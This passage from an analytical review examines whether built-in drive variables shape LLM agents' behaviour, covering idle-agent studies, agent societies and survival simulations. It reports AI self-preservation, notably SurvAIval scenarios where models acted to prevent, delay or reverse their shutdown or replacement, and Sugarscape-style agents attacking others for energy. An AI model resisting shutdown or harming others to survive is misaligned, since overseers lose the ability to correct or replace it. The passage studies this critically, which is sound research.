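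Their condition does, however, point to what John's tiredness lacks, which is any effect of past experience. His energy falls at the same average rate after a hundred naps as after none. Random decay makes his afternoons hard to predict, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil have in mind an agent that is hard to predict because nobody else has had the same experiences.

### A thirst that nobody typed in

If a hand-set number is the problem, a designer could use a search to find it instead. Singh, Lewis and Barto did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), using agents that learn from reward in a grid of 36 squares. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one agent's world to the next. An agent scored a point of "fitness", the stand-in for reproductive success, for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat.

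The agent learned from a reward that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and it never received its fitness score directly. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions of this reward, let agents live for 75,000 steps with each, and compared the agents' average fitness. They present this search as a model of what evolution does, though it was exhaustive and did not simulate breeding and mutation.

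The best reward penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward that outperformed the best fitness-only reward also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents drank enough but didn't eat often enough. In a second experiment, the boxes held no food until halfway through the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening boxes mildly attractive from the start, so the agents had practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps by the time the food appeared.

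Singh and colleagues' search set the penalty for thirst at 0.04 and found rewards that made agents play with boxes. No programmer chose either result, although the researchers chose the fitness score, the worlds and the range of rewards to search. The agent still can't revise its reward, any more than John can revise his decay rate. The reward stays the same for life, and experience changes only what the agent expects from each place and action. If a programmer had copied the winning numbers into another agent by hand, it would have learned in the same way.

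### Nine thousand goals in a kitchen

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, let the goals themselves change. An "autotelic" agent pursues goals it generates itself. Their agent, LMA3, starts in a text-only kitchen with no list of goals and acts at random. After each episode of 25 steps, ChatGPT describes up to ten things the agent has achieved, and the program stores each description as a goal, along with the actions that led to it. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises goals from this store. After that, ChatGPT also proposes larger goals and breaks each into two to four smaller goals that the agent has already mastered.

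In 10,000 episodes the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, compared with the 69 that Colas and colleagues wrote by hand for a conventional agent. The goals included wasting food, packing potatoes and apples into the dishwasher, and putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. This case is much closer to the monkey with the stone than John's nap is, because the agent's past actions determine which goals it can build next.

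The figure overstates the agent's inventiveness, though. Most of the goals began as descriptions of something the agent had already done, often by accident, and two differently worded goals can refer to the same act. The larger goals, which ChatGPT proposed in advance, added only a little variety, and all of them were recipes of some kind. ChatGPT also judged whether the agent had reached a goal, and in a check of 100 episodes it was wrong about 9% of the time.

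LMA3's designers had more influence over its goals than the phrase "self-generated" suggests. Their prompts include instructions to look for interesting or creative goals, along with worked examples. When Colas and colleagues replaced eleven simple examples with eleven more elaborate ones, the variety of goals rose sharply. They argue that people also take most of their goals from others, such as finishing college or learning the piano, and they use the language model as a crude substitute for that culture. The comparison is fair about where goals come from, but a student can decide that college was a mistake, while LMA3 has no step at which it could lose interest in finding new goals.

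| Design | Who or what set the drive or goals | What the agent's experience can change | What the designers keep fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Agents | The designers | Current levels, plans and memories | The needs, their decay rates and the threshold |
| D2A | The designers, with a random draw for the targets | Current levels and choice of activity | The desires, targets and decay rates, and the instruction to satisfy the desires |
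| Singh and colleagues' agents | A search through thousands of rewards | What the agent expects from each place and action | The reward for life, and before that the fitness score, the worlds and the candidate rewards |
| LMA3 | A language model, working from what the agent has done | The store of goals and skills | The prompts and examples, the model, the kitchen and the possible actions |

### Which versions of the three positions survive

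The critics' simplest objection is that John's tiredness isn't his because people set it. This fails because whether Alice acted on her own when she visited her neighbour would then depend on whether a person or a random draw picked the number 9. The critics can still object to control that continues during the run, as with the frozen moods, and to a drive that works the same way whatever the agent experiences. Their argument about stakes still stands, because it doesn't depend on who set the number.

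The defenders can still claim that a drive set by a designer can be the starting point for an agent's own goals, but not that having such a drive is enough. The parity argument applies equally to the lunch program, and typing in an endorsement of the drive adds very little. LMA3 has a better case than John for having goals of its own because its history shapes its goals, even though it has no hunger, fatigue or loneliness.

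People who think it is easy to read too much into signs of initiative end up with more evidence to distrust. A character may say it likes being the way it is because of one line in its description, and thousands of novel goals can come from a prompt that requests novelty. A more informative test would be to give two copies of John the same settings but different experiences for a week, then check whether they came to want different things. If swapping their memories also swapped what they wanted, the difference would have come from their experiences.

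## What agents do when no drives are built in

Even if swapping memories between two copies of John Lin also swapped what they wanted, his energy number might have played no part. A language model has learned from text about people who nap, eat lunch and take up hobbies, so a character could do all of these without a number that falls over time. In D2A's results from an ordinary morning, seeing the desire values brought no clear advantage, which suggests the same. If the model and the wording of its prompt would produce the same activity anyway, who set the drive matters much less.

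### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, but no task. Each time a model finished a response, the program called it again with the full history, and the model's closing remarks served as a note to itself. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agents had no variable for hunger, boredom or curiosity that changed between cycles.

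All 18 agents kept busy, and Szeider sorted what they did into three patterns.

| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent on experiments on itself | Runs spent on philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent devised a variant of a search algorithm based on ant trails, wrote code it had no way to run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead and called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery".

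The patterns depend on the model more than chance would allow. If someone shuffled the 18 results at random, three or more of the six models would stick to a single pattern only about once in a hundred shuffles. Szeider drew up the patterns after seeing the runs, however, and used settings that left little randomness in the output, which makes three similar runs less surprising. (Grok 4 varied anyway, at the least random setting of all.)

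The model therefore chose the activity, but Szeider had asked for activity of some kind. The prompt describes each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and includes the line "you must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that explores for ten cycles is following instructions. The operator also gave some direction. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that it should explore without guidance and generate its own goals. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, so some of these agents were not working in isolation.

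Agents produced much less when given shorter instructions. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of realistic office files, such as a hospital's staffing records, with one of three open-ended prompts. The shortest was "Do what you want." In 80.3% of 1,800 runs, the agent reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. The agent produced a file or a task of its own choosing in 18.7% of runs, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a summary.

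Nearly all of the other agents still opened the records, and many kept rereading the same ones. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, although Kozachek and Srivastava had given it no way to ask for one. Some of what they count as idleness may therefore be an agent waiting for instructions.

The differences between models were again very large. Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any open-ended run, while Apertus 8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of them. But more than half of Apertus's runs yielded only boilerplate, such as a file that said "hello world", so a model can often act unprompted without producing much of substance.

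Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. With Kozachek and Srivastava's prompts and an empty folder, it produced a file or a task of its own in 10.7% of runs. In Szeider's study, all three of its runs consisted largely of self-study. The two studies count different things, since Kozachek and Srivastava would class much of that self-study as reflection. Even so, the gap makes it hard to claim that this model starts projects whenever it is left alone.

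Most of the models in both studies are now old or small. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) used a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, to control a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island has no food, fatigue or score. The program sent the word "Begin" and then an automatic prompt to continue whenever the model stopped. Every hour it reset the island and the conversation but kept the agent's notes.

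Over thirty hours, the thirteen agents built towers, set up the cubes as bowling pins and tested the world's physics. One agent laid out a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. It began each hour by checking its notes for what it had already made, then picked something new, such as an anchor or a butterfly. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil asked for goals that depend on an agent's own history, and this agent had such goals even though the system had no drive variable.

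The agent still had a drive, but it was written in prose. Instead of a boredom number, the model received a file called SOUL.md that described the agent as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file, but they shortened the system prompt at the same time, so any difference could come from either change. These agents still received the automatic prompt to continue, which is itself a strong push to act. Some agents rested by repeatedly answering the prompt with a single full stop until the next activity began.

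### One paragraph of encouragement

*TerraLingua* (2026) measures the effect of a few sentences more directly. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they can move, eat, talk, reproduce and leave short texts, called artifacts, for others to read and edit. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step. It dies when its energy runs out or when its lifespan of at most 100 steps ends. All the agents run on the same mid-sized open model, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

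In three of the experiment's conditions, the researchers changed only the closing paragraph of the prompt, with five runs of each.

| Closing paragraph | Artifacts per agent | Average steps before the population died out or the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| The agent has no set goal and may explore, survive, cooperate, fight or do anything else | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| The agent is "driven by a desire to create and innovate" | 9.62 | 108 |

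Asking the agents to be creative quadrupled the number of artifacts and wiped out the population. These societies lasted 108 steps, barely longer than one full lifespan, so they more or less ended with their first generation. According to a language model's coding of the logs, the creative agents neglected food and almost never reproduced.

TerraLingua's energy number has greater consequences than John Lin's, because an agent dies when it reaches zero. Even so, a sentence about innovation made the agents attend less to their energy. Two other conditions give a rough idea of how much the need itself affects output. Agents in both could see their last twenty steps, but food was scarce in one and plentiful in the other. Plentiful food raised output from 2.84 to 3.70 artifacts per agent, whereas the closing paragraph changed it by up to seven. With five runs per condition, the difference between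 the food conditions could be chance, as could the difference between 1,590 and 1,671 steps.

In the condition with no closing paragraph, the rest of the prompt still called each agent "an autonomous living being" and listed personality traits, including one for "fertility" that ranged from a low to a strong reproductive drive. It also required exactly one action per turn from a menu that included creating an artifact. The agents that made an average of 2.33 artifacts each had energy, mortality, a personality and an obligation to act, so this result doesn't show what the model would do without any of these.

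*OpenLife* (2026) is more ambitious but has the same limitation. It gave six agents a budget-based "metabolism", ran them on the open internet for about twelve weeks, and describes a shift from reactive to spontaneous activity. Because all six had the metabolism, that result doesn't separate its effect from those of the model, the memory or the instructions.

### Survival without an order to survive

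*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. The agents use two units of energy to move and one to stay put. The prompt includes the rules that an agent dies when its energy runs out and that it can kill another agent to take its energy, but does not give survival as a goal.

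In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another test, a single agent was sent north to collect treasure, and in one version it had to cross a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. Masumori and Ikegami report the results as percentages. These are all multiples of one-sixth, and the published spreads fit six trials per condition, so the table below converts them to counts.

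| Model | Trials with an attack, of 6 | The same, when the prompt called it a game | Complied with the lethal task, of 6 | Complied with the safe task, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
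| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text has the two attack results the other way round from its table. The counts here follow the table.)

The best-known result is GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3%, or five of six trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced it to one in six, or 16.7%. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about 8% of the time, so the effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six trials, and in all six when the prompt mentioned a game.

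Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival behaviour from human writing. People often write about protecting themselves, finding food and weighing risks, and a model that predicts such text may learn the same habits. As evidence, Masumori and Ikegami point out that agents looked for food and reproduced without being told to. They also found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording.

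A rival explanation is that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story. The prompt mentions energy, death and killing, and at every step it includes the agent's age in "steps survived" and a list of its attackers. The agent is then asked for its "thoughts and feelings" and given a line for naming a victim. A novelist given this prompt would probably write about a struggle for survival. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", which would fit such a story.

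GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt included a sentence about a game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct, which would have less reason to operate in a game, but GPT-4o could also have been continuing a story whose genre had changed. A better test would keep the rule that the agent disappears at zero energy but remove the usual vocabulary of combat and starvation. GPT-4o should still take the other agent's points if it has a general tendency to survive, but should do so less often if it was continuing survival stories. The energy number can't explain the difference between five attacks and one, because it was the same in both conditions.

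The poison test is also ambiguous. GPT-4o reliably collected the treasure by the safe route but complied only twice when the route was lethal. It may have been preserving itself, or it may have concluded that it would die before it could deliver the treasure. The three models that complied every time moved about seven squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe map, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that stayed out gave up very little by refusing.

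None of Szeider's 18 agents tried to continue beyond the end of its session or complained that its existence came in separate cycles. Their prompt mentioned neither energy nor death. The models were mostly different from those tested in a survival setting, so the comparison is loose, but the results fit the idea that such a setting brings out survival behaviour that the same kind of system doesn't otherwise show.

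The closest study of newer models, *SurvAIval* (by Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that built ValuePlanner), uses office work instead of a grid. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. Fifteen models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of episodes.

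Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google trained both models on human writing, so a survival habit absorbed from text can't be the whole explanation unless later training can suppress most of it.

Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what the agent does and trace the incentive for it to the agent's objective. An agent with any unfinished job has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't finish the job otherwise, and this reason doesn't require a stored level of fear or hunger. The agent blocked the desired outcome in 24% of episodes when it faced deletion, compared with 12% when it faced a restriction.

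### Preferences without a falling number

A model with no drive variable can also have stable leanings towards some activities. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do a wide range of tasks. Explaining computer code scored high, and counting to a billion scored low. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. The type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings.

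In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and then do it. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, its ratings of the two were about the same. Another language model graded the work and gave somewhat higher marks on tasks the models had rated highly. The correlations between ratings and marks ran from 0.33 to 0.41, so the ratings account for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in marks.

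This is evidence that the model can supply preferences that a designer might otherwise specify. It doesn't show that the model would act on its own, since Nahum and colleagues provided every task and asked for every choice. Unlike hunger, the preferences couldn't build up through neglect or fade once the model had done enough coding, because each session started afresh. The ratings and the choices may agree only because both reflect what the model has learned about which tasks people find appealing.

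Adding a single sentence that offered a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made models choose the task more often, although no model was going to receive any money. A sentence calling the effort futile lowered both and also made the work worse, but encouraging sentences didn't reliably improve it. John Lin's energy number also works only through added words. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

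### Experiments that would isolate the drive variable

Most of these experiments changed the prompt without changing the drive, or had no drive to change. Wang, Chiu and Chiu did change the drive's value by starting needs at zero, but they never removed the variable. Finding out what a drive variable contributes requires keeping the model, the world and the rest of the prompt constant while changing one property of the variable at a time. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) offers a sensible standard for such work, which is to count a result from a society of language-model agents only if it survives changes to incidental details of the implementation.

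The name of the drive seems to be one of those details. Suppose the program replaced "tired" with "low in G0034" and added that resting raises G0034. If John Lin napped as often as before, the stated rule would be enough to produce his naps. If he stopped, his earlier naps must have depended on what the model had learned about tired people. If a third version used the meaningless name without the explanation, any naps John still took would have to come from the rest of the prompt, such as the time of day.

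That last version is necessary because models often keep acting when the instruction is meaningless. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the model either act or ask what it was meant to do. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation made the next step obvious, such as putting down an object it was carrying, and 28.9% when there was still a choice to make.

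Liu and colleagues removed the meaning from a task, not from a need, so their experiment doesn't test hunger. But it does show how a renamed drive could mislead an experimenter. If John goes to lunch while "low in G0034", it may be because it is noon and he is in the kitchen.

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents have simulated "hormone" levels. When the cortisol level passes its threshold, the program adds a set message to the prompt saying that the agent feels strong guilt and an impulse to put its mistake right. To test whether the hormone level matters, a second group of agents could have no such level and receive the same message in every prompt. If they made amends just as often, the level's only contribution would have been to control when the message appeared.

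The description of an easily bored agent on the island and TerraLingua's call for creativity each express a motive as a fixed sentence. Agents in both studies showed plenty of activity, but neither study compared the sentence with a numerical value for the same motive. D2A comes closer by comparing its agent with a ReAct agent that had no access to the desire values, but the two agents also planned differently.

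Randomising the number would test the homeostatic part of the design. One way is to record when "tired" enters John's prompt during a normal day, then give a second John the same words at the same moments, whatever he does. Psychologists call this a yoked control. After the first John sleeps for an hour, "tired" no longer appears in his prompts, but it may still appear in the second John's after an equally long nap. If judges found both days equally believable, and both Johns rested about as much, the link between resting and energy would have no visible effect.

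The clock needs a test of its own because the loop repeats its question for as long as energy stays low. Suppose the model answers a tired John's prompt with a nap one time in five, regardless of its earlier answers. The chance that he naps within an hour depends on how often the program asks:

chance of a nap = 1 − 0.8^(number of prompts in the hour)

With the usual four prompts an hour, the chance is 59%. With one prompt an hour it is 20%, and with one every five minutes it is 93%. If the experimenter adjusted the decay so that energy still fell by a point an hour, John would be equally tired in all three cases, but his apparent need for sleep would differ more than fourfold because of how often he was prompted.

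*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) applies a blunter version of this test to commercial assistants and other agents, asking whether what they do while idle would continue if its trigger were removed. It concludes that none of the task agents' idle activity would continue, including Hermes's background work, because a clock triggers all of it. The one design that passes is a companion with moods that change over time and a background "thought engine". That is a point in favour of internal states, but the engine also needs a loop to run it, and the companion passes only if that loop counts as part of the agent rather than as a trigger.

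| Change to the drive variable | Closest experiment so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a meaningless name | Liu and colleagues replaced a task with "xxxx" | Whether a renamed need would still change a plan |
| Replace it with a fixed sentence | *TerraLingua* varied a motivational paragraph | How the sentence compares with a number for the same motive |
| Randomise it | Humanoid Agents, where decay is random but rest still restores energy | Whether the agent's own rest has to affect its energy |
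| Change only the clock | *The Autonomous Agency Scale* considered removing triggers | How activity varies with the rate of prompting |

Nobody appears to have run any of the four tests on a stored need such as hunger or energy. The tests would need more than the five or six runs per condition used in TerraLingua and the survival study. If John napped on 60% of days with a working energy number and on 40% with a shuffled one, an experimenter would need about 100 simulated days per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Humanoid Agents costs $2 to $5 per simulated day to run, so the 200 days would cost $400 to $1,000.
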